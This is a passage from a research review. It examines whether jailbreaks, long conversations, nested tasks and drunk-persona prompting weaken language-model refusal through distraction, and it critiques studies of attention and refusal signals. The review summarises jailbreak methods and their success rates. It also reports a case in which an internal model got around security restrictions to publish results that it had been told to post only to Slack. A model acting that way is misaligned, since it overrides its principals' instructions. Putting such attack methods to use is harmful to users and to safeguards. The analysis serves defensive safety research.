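The success rate also changed unevenly with length. With a hostile instruction, it typically rose, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length. Attention to the request should decline steadily under dilution, so dilution alone can't explain the dip. Models may have lost some of their ability to answer at intermediate lengths, but Kim and colleagues, unlike Hadeliya and colleagues, did not run harmless tasks alongside the harmful ones to check this.

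The choice of requests also limits the experiment. Kim and colleagues kept 50 requests that the models had refused in short prompts with an ordinary instruction. Removing ambiguous cases this way is sensible for measuring attacks, but it meant that, with that instruction, refusals could only stay the same or fall as prompts grew longer, so the experiment could not have detected an increase like GPT-4.1-nano's.

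### Long conversations

Refusal often weakens in long conversations, which can grow as long as any padded prompt. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and an automated classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

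Between 85 and 100 percent of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request, compared with 38 to 61 percent of sixth replies and 15 to 44 percent of fifty-first replies. These are rates per reply, so they did not fall just because longer conversations have more chances for a failure. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and request, so the estimates are precise for these two requests but may not hold for others.

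Persuasion is an obvious alternative to distraction as an explanation, because the simulated user kept pressing. Salmani and Lewis report that as the conversations went on, the classifier labelled more of the user's messages as safe, yet the model's replies continued to get worse. This seems to count against persuasion, since the latest message alone evidently did not determine the reply. But as Salmani and Lewis point out, a user can still pursue a harmful aim with a harmless-looking message that refers back to earlier parts of the conversation. The model's own concessions also stay in the conversation. Once it has given part of an answer, continuing is consistent with what it has already said. This resembles many-shot jailbreaking, except that the model has written the examples itself.

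Researchers could separate the effects of distraction from those of persuasion by varying the two independently before making the same final request, following the logic of the balanced-placebo design.

| | Neutral earlier messages | Persuasive earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Short conversation** | Baseline | Persuasion alone |
| **Long conversation** | Length alone | Both |

Salmani and Lewis in effect compared the first cell with the last. If distraction is responsible, a long conversation about gardening should also weaken refusal of the request that follows it, whereas if persuasion is responsible, a few well-chosen messages should produce most of the effect. Even the "length alone" cell would not isolate narrowed attention, because models are also less familiar with long conversations from safety training.

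### What developers report

OpenAI has seen safeguards weaken outside the laboratory. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it acknowledged that its safeguards were sometimes less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later might give an answer that violated its safeguards.

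Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models maintained over 95 percent reliability in long conversations. The company used a new test set of conversations chosen because failure was likely. The result suggests that training can reduce the weakness, though the company did not break it down in a way that showed why the earlier models had failed.

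More recent reports are mostly favourable, but they provide little evidence about the effect of length itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". It also did better than earlier models against automated attackers that adapt over several turns, including some quite different from those used in its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations, but handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models.

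Anthropic similarly found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns. Safety instructions in the system prompt improved how both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, in single-turn and multi-turn tests. Such instructions are inhibiting cues, so it would be useful to know whether they helped more as conversations grew longer. Anthropic also notes that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the aim of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. That could reduce later failures even if the model handles long conversations no differently, because the user would have fewer concessions to build on.

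The human theory fits one kind of failure in long conversations with people in distress better than it fits an ordinary jailbreak. The cues to act and to refuse are usually in the same words, but in these conversations they can be far apart. A question that looks ordinary by itself may be dangerous because of something the person wrote much earlier. The instigating cue is then immediate and the inhibiting cue remote, as they were for the insulted man in the bar.

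OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training aimed at this problem. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in tests about suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in tests about harm to others. These gains show that earlier models often failed to act on a cue from much earlier in the conversation, but not whether they attended too little to the cue or failed to infer what it implied for the later request.

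When an agent works alone for hours, there is no user trying to persuade it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports on an internal model that sometimes took unwanted actions during long tasks. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack. It also published them on GitHub because the benchmark's instructions said to, and it got around security restrictions to do so. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

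This is closer to a loss of restraint through limited attention than anything in the conversational evidence, because nobody was repeatedly pressuring the model. If the model loses track of an instruction to hold back, a more recent instruction to act can take over. But OpenAI gave no figures for the effect of the memory training and did not attribute the GitHub case to forgetting. The model was also unusually persistent in pursuing its goals, so it may have remembered the restriction and worked around it.

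## Tests with nested tasks, divided tasks and drunken language

The dieters who held nine digits in memory had to do two things at once. The closest counterpart for a model is a harmful request that is nested inside another task or competes with one. Padding and long conversations lengthen the input but don't necessarily give the model a second task.

*DeepInception* (2023) reported that models rejected harmful requests when asked directly but accepted them inside nested fiction, and linked this to concealed intent. *Cognitive Overload Attack* (2024) overloaded models and, according to Adapala, succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time. *Multi-Stream Perturbation Attack* (2026) used simultaneous tasks against models that reason before answering. It attributed the attack's effect to both a shortage of resources for detecting harm and safety training that relies on complete, ordered text.

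Of these explanations, only the one based on a shortage of resources resembles the human theory. It assumes that models have a capacity that extra work can use up.

### What "cognitive overload" would mean

The term comes from cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988. The theory holds that human working memory has a limited capacity. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, and extraneous load comes from how the task is presented, for example with irrelevant text around an arithmetic problem. Overload occurs when the total load exceeds capacity. *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025) applies the theory to language models and argues that their performance hits a ceiling when demands exceed an "effective attention budget".

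Adapala's version adds the number of relevant tokens to the number of distracting ones and predicts that performance will drop sharply once the total exceeds the model's capacity. The results show no such drop. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell from 85 percent to 82, 78 and 72 percent as the load of irrelevant text rose to 20, 50 and 80 percent. A threshold could still exist if it differed between questions, since averaging would smooth out the drops, but these figures give no evidence of one.

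The kind of added text also mattered. Neutral filler of matching length left accuracy at 82 percent, and distractors did more harm when they resembled the main task. This looks more like confusion between similar material than a limit on capacity. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 65 to 55 percent, but the trend was not significant, and many of its replies broke off before the final answer. The evidence for a load limit therefore comes from one model.

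*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 reasoning models on logic puzzles, separately varying difficulty, length and the share of relevant statements. Increasing length reduced accuracy the most. GPT-5 solved all the puzzles with 20 statements but only 76 percent of those with 250. Accuracy was typically lowest when between a quarter and half of the statements were relevant, and it often recovered towards both extremes. If irrelevant statements simply used up capacity, accuracy should have fallen steadily as their share rose. It probably didn't because, at a fixed length, more irrelevant statements leave fewer relevant steps to follow.

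Some apparent overload in this study came from a token limit. On the longest puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the 32,000-token limit for prompt and answer combined in 268 of 350 attempts. Kaiser and colleagues also caution that "load" in a model means computational constraints, not the limits of biological working memory.

### What a second task costs

If extra work weakens refusal by using up capacity, it should also make harmless tasks harder. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) changed only how each problem was presented. The table gives the average accuracy of five open models.

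| Condition | Mathematics | Chains of facts | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second task | 88.3% | 97.2% | 45.0% |
| Second task: remembering words | 88.5% | 95.9% | 38.5% |
| Second task: counting keywords | 82.2% | 94.8% | 40.8% |
| Second task: arithmetic | 85.1% | 94.3% | 38.6% |
| Statements in order | 89.5% | 97.9% | 49.7% |
| Statements shuffled between problems | 55.1% | 83.7% | 18.5% |

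Adding a second task never lowered scores by more than 6.5 percentage points, while shuffling the text lowered them by between 14 and 34. The memory task, which most resembles the one given to dieters, had no measurable effect on mathematics. A jailbreak that interleaves several tasks both adds work and breaks up the text, and these figures suggest that breaking up the text could easily matter more.

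Gupta and colleagues also trained a small classifier to estimate load from a model's activations before the model answers. It was good at recognising the kinds of load it had trained on, but when they left second tasks out of the training, it recognised them little better than chance. This is evidence against load being a single internal quantity, although a shared limit might not show up in the features they chose.

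Adding a second task also lowers performance more when the first is difficult. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *REST*, put several problems in one prompt. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on school mathematics barely changed, from 96.20 to 96.16 percent, but on a competition for strong students it fell from 82 to 52 percent. Raising the output limit made a negligible difference, so the models were not just reaching that limit. Recognising a plainly worded harmful request is presumably closer in difficulty to the school problems, in which case load alone should have little effect on refusal. Load might matter more when the request is disguised and the harm is already hard to recognise.

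In more recent models, too, a second task lowers performance only in some cases. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how many identical items a model could reliably count while doing a second task, and compared this with control tasks of matched length. Claude Sonnet 5's limit fell to 67 percent of its usual value when it also had to follow a chain of pointers. Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell to 81 percent when it also had to apply a rule to a grid, but a control task lowered it to 91 percent, and the difference between the two was not reliable. Another second task lowered the limit no more than the controls did in either model. Dai and Fan conclude that the results do not establish a shared resource.

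These tasks test ability, whereas disinhibition means failing to apply a restraint. A better comparison is a harmless instruction that the model must keep following while it does another task. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave models problems along with formatting instructions and found that each interfered with the other. Models followed the formatting instructions less reliably and also did worse on the problems. DeepSeek's score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.8 to 68.4 percent. But in two of three models, compliance with the formatting instructions did not fall steadily as the number of problems grew.

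In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, and measured how likely the word then became. They report that the prohibition made the word more likely and that longer distraction strengthened this effect. But one of their main measures uses the probability after the longest distraction as its baseline, so a positive score means the word was *more* likely after less distraction. This fits the instruction priming the word and the priming then fading, which is nearly the opposite of restraint failing under load. The largest instruction-trained model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no such effect.

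### Whether load misdirects attention

Even a real load effect might be unrelated to where a model attends. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) examined this with the *n*-back, the letter-matching task that Volz and colleagues had people do while eating. Fifteen models with up to 14 billion parameters did worse as *n* grew, much as people do.

When the models missed a true match, the attention heads most important for the task attended elsewhere in only 7 to 16 percent of cases. Sharpening those heads' attention raised sensitivity, the standardised distance between responses to matches and non-matches, by a median of 0.05, while partly erasing the identity of the other letters raised it by 0.60. The models had mostly attended to the right letter, but the other letters then interfered with the decision.

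In false alarms, by contrast, attention usually did go to a decoy, a matching letter in the wrong position. But a simple classifier could tell from the model's activations that the position was wrong, so the model had the information and failed to use it. If refusal fails in the same way, a distracted model could attend to a harmful request and still not refuse it. Matching letters is very different from refusing harmful requests, but the experiment shows that a human-like decline under load is not evidence of human-like narrowing.

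### Separating load from disguise

Nesting a request or interleaving it with others changes at least four things at once. It adds load, can hide the request, can give the request a new apparent purpose (such as finishing a story), and produces a kind of text that is probably rare in safety training. Any of these could increase compliance. Deeper nesting usually increases all four together, so even a smooth relation between depth and compliance would not show that load is responsible.

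A study of reading offers a way to separate some of them. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed arithmetic into sentences and asked seven models what the sentences meant. Some sentences were implausible, such as one in which a cocktail blends a bartender. A reader with too little spare capacity may assume the more plausible meaning, that the bartender blends the cocktail. The models were told to solve the arithmetic in one condition and ignore it in the other. The arithmetic interrupted the text equally in both, so any difference in the results had to come from the instructions and the extra work.

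GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini relied more on plausibility when they had to solve the arithmetic. The other four models did about equally badly whether they solved it or ignored it, so most of their difficulty came from the disrupted text. Without the condition in which models ignored the arithmetic, all seven might have seemed overloaded.

A clean test of refusal would apply the same logic. Researchers would present the harmful request in the same plain words every time, outside any story, next to a harmless second task. They would vary the difficulty of that task while keeping the length, layout and order of answers constant. They would also include a condition in which the model ignores the second task, and test harmless requests of similar difficulty in every condition to check the model's capacity.

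| Refusal of harmful requests | Accuracy on harmless requests | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Falls even when the model ignores the second task | High | The surrounding text weakens refusal, through unfamiliarity or dilution |
| Falls as the second task gets harder | High | Load weakens restraint in particular |
| Falls as the second task gets harder | Falls as well | The model may be breaking down generally |
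| Does not change | Falls | Load reduces ability but not restraint |

The second row would be the best evidence for a disinhibition-like effect. Varying the task's difficulty matters more than comparing it with the ignored task, because an instruction to ignore the other text may draw attention to the request. Researchers could then disguise the request in half of the trials to see whether load and disguise reinforce each other. They should also record what the model produces, because Grok refused less often under padding but the harm it did barely changed.

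### Models that write as if drunk

In *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities*, Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere (2026) used persona prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to make models write like drunk people, instead of adding tasks. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests. Attack success rates ranged from 21 to 90 percent with the persona, from 41 to 74 percent after fine-tuning and from 35 to 53 percent after reinforcement learning, though not every method was available for every model. An automated judge counted a reply as a success if it offered seemingly related information, so some of the successful replies may have been rambling and of little use.

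The privacy results are more mixed than the headline finding that drunken language increases leaks. In stories where one character knows another's secret, GPT-4 wrongly approved of sharing it 6 percent of the time normally, 54 percent with a drunk persona and 75 percent after fine-tuning. But when GPT-4 had to write what a character should say, it gave away the secret every time without the drunken style and slightly less often with it. Mistral 7B leaked more with the persona and less after either kind of training. The two Llama models wrongly approved of sharing every time even without drunken language, so their rate on that measure could not rise.

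Shetty and colleagues compare the models' language and failures with those of intoxicated people. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the open models predicted real drunk messages better and scored higher on a classifier of drunken text. The models' failures, such as oversharing, also resemble things people do when drunk. Neither similarity concerns the cause, and Shetty and colleagues say they do not claim to model intoxication itself.

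The persona condition most resembles the placebo group in an alcohol experiment. The model has a cue that it is drunk and has learned from human writing how drunk people are supposed to behave, but nothing has reduced its capacity or given it a competing task. Expectancy theory attributes drunken behavior to this kind of learned belief. If anything, such beliefs seem to affect models more than people, since belief alone had no reliable effect on aggression in the experiments that Bushman and Cooper combined.

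Shetty and colleagues also ran controls that complicate this interpretation. They asked two models to adopt a sober but uninhibited persona, or only to make spelling and grammar mistakes.

| Model | Drunk persona | Sober but uninhibited | Mistakes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 45% | 35% | 26% |
| Llama 2 7B | 31% | 17% | 44% |

In GPT-3.5, the drunk role had more effect than the mistakes, which fits the expectancy account fairly well. In Llama 2, mistakes alone worked better than the role, which does not fit it. Fine-tuning three models on ordinary dialogue with added typing errors produced success rates of 40, 50 and 85 percent, compared with 51, 63 and 74 percent after fine-tuning on drunk messages. Shetty and colleagues conclude that surface style alone does not drive the harm. But in some models it seems to account for most of the effect, which suggests that the cause is unfamiliar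 text or the weakening of safety that even harmless fine-tuning can produce.

A serious objection to treating the drunken style as mere expectation is that many of the training messages came from people who had been drinking. If alcohol had narrowed their attention, their messages would mostly be about whatever was immediate and leave out the consequences. A model that learns to predict such messages might learn to weigh cues in the same lopsided way, and so reproduce the narrowing as well as the spelling. Fine-tuning also changed the parameters of the open models' attention heads, so one can't assume that their attention stayed the same.

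The drunk persona changed more than GPT-4's style. When asked which characters knew a secret, GPT-4 was wrong 12 percent of the time normally and 90 percent of the time with the persona. The increase in errors could be a real loss of ability, or the model could be playing someone too drunk to answer properly.

The objection is plausible for fine-tuned models but weaker for the persona, which changed no parameters and still produced more compliance than fine-tuning in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To test whether a model is impaired or only acting drunk, researchers could check whether the correct answer can still be read from its activations when it answers wrongly, as Gong did with letters. They could also add a prominent warning, which should make a model whose attention has narrowed more cautious than its sober version, as it did with MacDonald and colleagues' drunk participants. There is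 no obvious reason to expect the same of a model playing a reckless drunk.

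## Measurements of attention and refusal signals inside models

If distraction keeps the parts of a model that produce refusal from detecting a harmful request, the share of attention on the request and the refusal component should both fall during an attack. Restoring the attention should then make the model refuse again. One study has measured attention during short attacks, and another has measured both attention and the refusal component during long reasoning. Neither study directly restored attention to the request, so the fall in attention could be a side effect of whatever makes the model comply.

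### Attention slipping

Hu and colleagues, in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much of its attention share a harmful request loses during an attack. For each attention head, they calculated

attention rate = request's attention share during the attack ÷ its share before the attack.

A rate of 1 means no change, and a rate of 0.5 means that the request has lost half its share.

Hu and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The main attack adds an automatically optimised string of mostly unintelligible text to the request. As the string improved, the attention rate fell in all four models, which they call attention slipping. In Gemma2 9B, the median across heads fell from about 0.8 to 0.3.

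The added string was always 60 tokens long, so dilution could explain why the rate started below 1, but not why it then fell from 0.8 to 0.3. The string must have become more salient relative to the request. For a head that gives the request only a small share of its attention, this fall corresponds to a drop of about 1 in the request's score advantage over the other text (ln(0.3 ÷ 0.8) = −0.98). If the scores had not changed, the surrounding text would have had to become about 2.7 times as long to cause the same fall.

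The median is a crude summary, though, because it treats a drop in a head's share from 0.1 to 0.03 percent the same as a drop from 50 to 15 percent. Most of the heads may also have nothing to do with refusal.

This attack is also hard to describe as a distraction, because the string gives the model no second task and barely lengthens the prompt. Hu and colleagues found similar falls in the attention rate under an attack that rewrites the text around a request and under many-shot jailbreaking with eight examples. In these tests, they started from finished jailbreaks and replaced some or all of the added text with a placeholder letter. When they kept more of the added text, the attack succeeded more often and the attention rate was lower.

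If attention to the request falls under every kind of jailbreak, that drop can't distinguish distraction-based jailbreaks from others. All jailbreaks may work partly by drawing attention away from the request. Another explanation is that almost any meaningful text would probably draw more attention than a row of placeholder letters, whether or not it made the model comply. Gautam and colleagues found that role-play prompts drew attention away to a similar extent in refused and successful attempts, which supports the second explanation.

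Hu and colleagues also tested two existing defences that alter parts of the prompt. Stronger settings raised the attention rate and lowered attack success, as one would expect if lost attention caused compliance. But both defences also damage the text added to the request, which could stop an attack for other reasons and return attention to the request as a by-product.

### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues tried to counter the loss of attention more directly with a method they call attention sharpening. They divided the attention scores for the prompt by a temperature *T* below 1 before applying softmax. They kept the total attention on the prompt the same, so the change only concentrated that attention on the highest-scoring tokens. This is the same operation as narrowing in the earlier worked examples, with *k* = 1/*T*.

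The researchers tested the method on jailbreak prompts from four kinds of attack, all of which had succeeded without it. They also measured how often, on ordinary prompts, a judge preferred each model's answers over those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Answers preferred, without sharpening | Answers preferred, with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
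| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma2 9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% | 80.7% |

The fall from 100 to 51 percent probably overstates the benefit. Some of the attacks would have failed on a second try even without sharpening, because the test set contained only successful prompts and a model's replies vary between attempts. A further test avoided this problem by optimising new attacks against the sharpened models. Average success was 42 percent without sharpening, 34 percent at a temperature of 0.4 and 23 percent at 0.2. Most of the benefit came from models that were easy to attack. Success against Qwen2.5 fell from 63 to 11 percent, while success against Llama 3.1 fell from 11 to 9 percent. Sharpening seems to have a real effect, though part of it could come from making the automatic search for an attack harder.

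This result is hard to explain if narrowed attention always weakens restraint, because sharpening should then have increased compliance. The more general form of the theory, in which narrowing favours whatever is most salient, is consistent with either result. Suppose a head divides its attention between a 20-token request with a score of 2 per token and 60 tokens of added text. The table shows the request's share of attention before and after sharpening at a temperature of 0.4.

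| Score of each added token | Request's share, normal attention | Request's share, sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 80% |
| 3 | 11% | 3% |

In the first row, the request gets less than half the attention only because the added text is longer, and sharpening corrects this. In the second row, the added text is more salient than the request, and sharpening removes most of the request's remaining attention.

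The second case could also lower attack success, because a model that misses the request may write something harmless instead. Hu and colleagues count such replies as failed attacks, just like refusals. The attention rates give some reason to suspect that the second case is common, because the added text had gained salience during the attack. Counting refusals separately from irrelevant replies and measuring the request's attention share after sharpening would both help settle this. The result does not show that sharpening restored attention to the request, or that restored attention caused refusal.

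Sharpening strengthens the strongest attention links, but weakening some of them also reduces attack success. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the same kind of optimised string. They took the strongest 1 percent of the attention links from the user's text to the last few tokens of the prompt and cut each to a tenth of its strength. Attack success fell from 60 percent to 9, 16 and 24 percent in three models, while scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by no more than about two percentage points. Optimised attacks may depend on a precise pattern of attention and fail when anything disturbs it. In that case, neither result shows whether attention was too narrow or too broad.

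### Lost attention or added influence

A string added to a prompt could make a model comply by drawing attention away from the request or by having an effect of its own. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked later parts of the text from attending to the string, one part at a time. When they blocked this attention for the tokens that close the prompt, just before the reply, almost every attack failed. Blocking it for other parts stopped attacks only occasionally.

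Blocking a link before softmax shifts its attention weight to the remaining text, including the request. The request's share of attention should therefore have risen, which comes close to restoring attention to it. But the same change also removed everything the string contributed, so the result can't show whether the extra attention to the request or the loss of the string's contribution mattered.

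The experiment that weakened the strongest links reduced the weights after softmax, so the request gained none of the weight that the string lost. Most attacks still failed, so for optimised strings, the string's own contribution may matter more than the attention the request loses. This evidence is not conclusive, because weakening the string's contribution also makes the request's contribution larger by comparison.

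### What attention weights leave out

Attention weights only partly show how much each token influences a head's output, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 adds a vector of length 0.3, which is five times as long. The vector's direction also matters, since a large contribution may point in a direction that doesn't affect refusal. Lindsay's general caution about explaining networks by their attention weights therefore applies to attention rates.

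Ben-Tov and colleagues measured what fraction of an attention layer's output came from each part of the prompt, at the last token before the reply. They counted only the component of each contribution that pointed in the direction of the total output. They tested 30 harmful requests, each followed by one of several kinds of text: optimised strings, random text, unrelated facts, formatting instructions, demands for a harmless opening, and hand-written jailbreaks. The optimised strings contributed over 1.5 times as much as the other kinds. When an attack succeeded, the harmful request typically contributed very little.

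This is better evidence that successful attacks can crowd out a request than the attention rates are, and it includes the comparison with ordinary text that the placeholder test lacked. Crowding out on this scale also seems unusual, since even the hand-written jailbreaks did not match it. None of the comparison texts was a long prompt or a competing task, so it is still unclear whether distraction has a similar effect.

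Strings that worked on more requests also tended to contribute more to the attention output in one of the later layers, with a correlation of 0.55. But the same relationship appeared among only the attempts that the model refused. A string can therefore take over much of the attention output without making the model comply.

Jailbreaks also work on a model without attention heads. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested Falcon-Mamba 7B, which carries information forward in a state that it updates with each token. Three kinds of jailbreak succeeded between 81.5 and 98 percent of the time. The model also has a refusal direction. Removing it raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 10.5 to 41.5 percent, whereas removing a random direction had almost no effect.

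A fall in attention weight is therefore not necessary for a jailbreak, although it could still be how some jailbreaks work in transformers. A model that keeps a running state might lose information about a request through a different mechanism. The three jailbreaks used a forced opening, role-play and fiction, so they provide little evidence about distraction in particular. In a separate test, though, the researchers appended up to 256 sentences to harmful prompts, and a simple classifier could still detect the harm from the model's activations.

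In Falcon-Mamba, a quantity called the step size sets how much each token changes the running state. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that a classifier reading only the step size could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but that holding the step size constant left refusal unchanged. Attention to a harmful request could likewise rise and fall with refusal without causing it.

### Refusal dilution in long reasoning

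Zhao and colleagues studied an attack that makes reasoning models do a lot of harmless reasoning before addressing a harmful request. It succeeded on 94 to 100 percent of requests to four commercial models. They attribute its success to refusal dilution, in which the harmless reasoning weakens the refusal signal. The attack resembles distraction more than an unintelligible string does, because it gives the model extra work.

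Researchers looked for this effect in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers. Removing its refusal direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11 to 91 percent, and adding the direction cut compliance with harmless ones from 94 to 1 percent. The direction evidently influences refusal strongly in this model, so tracking the refusal component makes sense.

The researchers combined the same harmless puzzle with harmful and harmless requests and recorded the model's reasoning about the puzzle. They then cut material from the middle of this reasoning to make versions from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens long. As the reasoning got longer, the refusal component fell for harmful requests, most of all in the late layers, but barely changed for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, showed a similar but weaker pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

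Cutting from the middle was sensible because it kept the beginning and end of the reasoning the same. The harmless requests are a weaker control than they appear, because they produce little refusal signal for longer reasoning to reduce.

The timing of the measurement is a more serious problem. Zhao and colleagues recorded the refusal component at the end of the model's reasoning about the puzzle, before it reasoned about the harmful request. The component may have been low because the model was still working on the puzzle, and it could have recovered when the model turned to the request. A measurement just before the final answer would be more informative. Zhao and colleagues also compared successful and failed attacks, but they measured at the end of the whole reply, where the signal could reflect what the model had already written.

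To exclude the effect of dilution, they also divided each head's attention on the harmful request by its attention on the puzzle in the prompt. This ratio averaged 0.190 with 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 0.158 with 4,000. Dilution from longer reasoning would reduce both shares by the same factor and leave the ratio unchanged, so the 17 percent fall must come from a change in relative salience. The change is small, equivalent to the request's pre-softmax scores falling by about 0.18 relative to the puzzle's.

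Dilution might have reduced the request's share of attention much more. With four times as much reasoning, the share could fall to about a quarter of its previous value with no change in scores, and the ratio would not reflect this. Zhao and colleagues also present attention maps from ten jailbroken replies, in which the first harmful tokens attended mostly to the harmless reasoning and little to the request. One would expect this under dilution, but without maps from replies after shorter reasoning, we can't tell how much attention the request had lost.

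Measurements of the attention ratio cover only 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, while those of the refusal component extend to 47,000. The small shift in salience may not continue beyond 4,000 tokens, and it may not explain the fall in the refusal component at much greater lengths.

### Removing heads and restoring attention

To test whether the affected heads matter for refusal, Zhao and colleagues picked the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning got longer. Removing six of these weakened the refusal component more than removing six random heads. Among the selected heads, removing those in earlier layers had a larger effect.

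This shows that some of the heads that lose attention to the request also support refusal, but not that the lost attention caused compliance. Removing a head eliminates everything it does, including its attention to the rest of the prompt, while long reasoning only changes how the head divides its attention. Compliance after long reasoning may therefore have another cause.

The comparison with random heads is also rather lenient, because heads that attend to the request at all are more likely to affect refusal than heads picked at random. A stricter control would remove heads that attend to the request just as much but whose attention to it doesn't fall as the reasoning gets longer. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect only on the refusal component, so the experiment doesn't show how many more harmful requests the model would have answered.

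Removing attention heads has more general limits, which *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) describes for its own similar experiment. A single activation can carry information for several tasks, so removing a head may impair abilities unrelated to refusal. The rest of the model can also compensate for a removed head, which would make the head look less important than it is.

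A direct test would restore the lost attention. Researchers could give the model long harmless reasoning, raise the request's attention scores in the selected heads until its share of attention matched the value after short reasoning, and check whether the model refused again. If it did, lost attention would be a cause of compliance. If it still complied, the loss would look more like a side effect.

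Such a test would need careful controls, as *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows for a jailbreak that forces the opening words of a reply. Under this attack, the model refused at most 7 percent of harmful requests. Replacing its activation at the start of the reply with the average activation for either harmful or harmless requests restored refusal to 100 percent. The recovery with the harmful average therefore does not prove that the attack worked by removing a harm signal.

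Adding only the direction associated with harm was a gentler intervention and worked better. It raised refusal to 42 percent when the researchers applied it in the first half of the window they studied, but only to 6 percent in the second half, even at double strength. Random directions of the same size reproduced a third to a half of the restored refusals. A test that restores attention to a harmful request should therefore also boost attention to a harmless passage by the same amount, and it may have to intervene early.

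### Whether longer reasoning weakens refusal

The behavioural evidence for refusal dilution is mixed. In a pilot study, Zhao and colleagues gave s1-32B, another open reasoning model, 100 harmful requests without the attack. It complied with 27 percent when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51 percent when it reasoned as usual, and 80 percent when the prompt encouraged it to reason at length.

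The differences are large, but the pilot did not include a harmless puzzle, so the model was presumably reasoning about the request itself. That reasoning may have produced a justification for complying, or led the model to treat the request as a problem to solve. The instruction to reason at length also changed the prompt, and could have encouraged a full answer. The pilot is therefore better evidence for a link between longer reasoning and compliance than for an effect of distraction.

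Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, using 50 requests, and found no clear difference between the levels.

| Reasoning effort | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 72% |
| Low | 76% |
| High | 68% |

The highest and lowest figures differ by only four requests, which is well within chance. Zhao and colleagues caution that the effort setting is not the same as reasoning length, which they don't report. But if minimal effort did keep the reasoning short, a success rate of 72 percent suggests that the attack doesn't need long reasoning. The way the prompt embeds the request in another task might be enough.

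Neither *Attention Slipping* nor the work on refusal dilution appears to have been independently replicated, but other studies of reasoning models offer related evidence. Yin and colleagues found, as in the pilot, that cutting reasoning short made some models refuse more often. They trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse, then applied it throughout the model's reasoning about harmful requests. In models with weak safety training, this estimate rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

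Dilution should weaken refusal gradually, because a few extra tokens hardly change the length of the text. Yin and colleagues instead traced the drop in refusal to a small set of attention heads that suppress it. The models had apparently detected the harm and kept that signal through most of their reasoning, so they had not simply lost track of the request.

The two findings may be compatible. The models Yin and colleagues tested were reasoning about the harmful request, while Qwen3-14B in the refusal dilution experiments was reasoning about a puzzle. The reasoning version of Qwen3 also showed little or no sudden drop. Refusal may weaken gradually in some models and drop suddenly at the end in others.

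The wording of the reasoning can matter much more than its length. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open models write several lines of reasoning for each request, then several answers for each line of reasoning. The answers varied less when the researchers held the reasoning fixed. One small model refused every time the first sentence of its reasoning noted that someone was asking how to commit a crime, but almost always complied when that sentence had the model itself trying to work out how someone might commit it. Both openings mentioned the crime and were about equally long, so dilution and a shortage of capacity are unlikely explanations for the difference.

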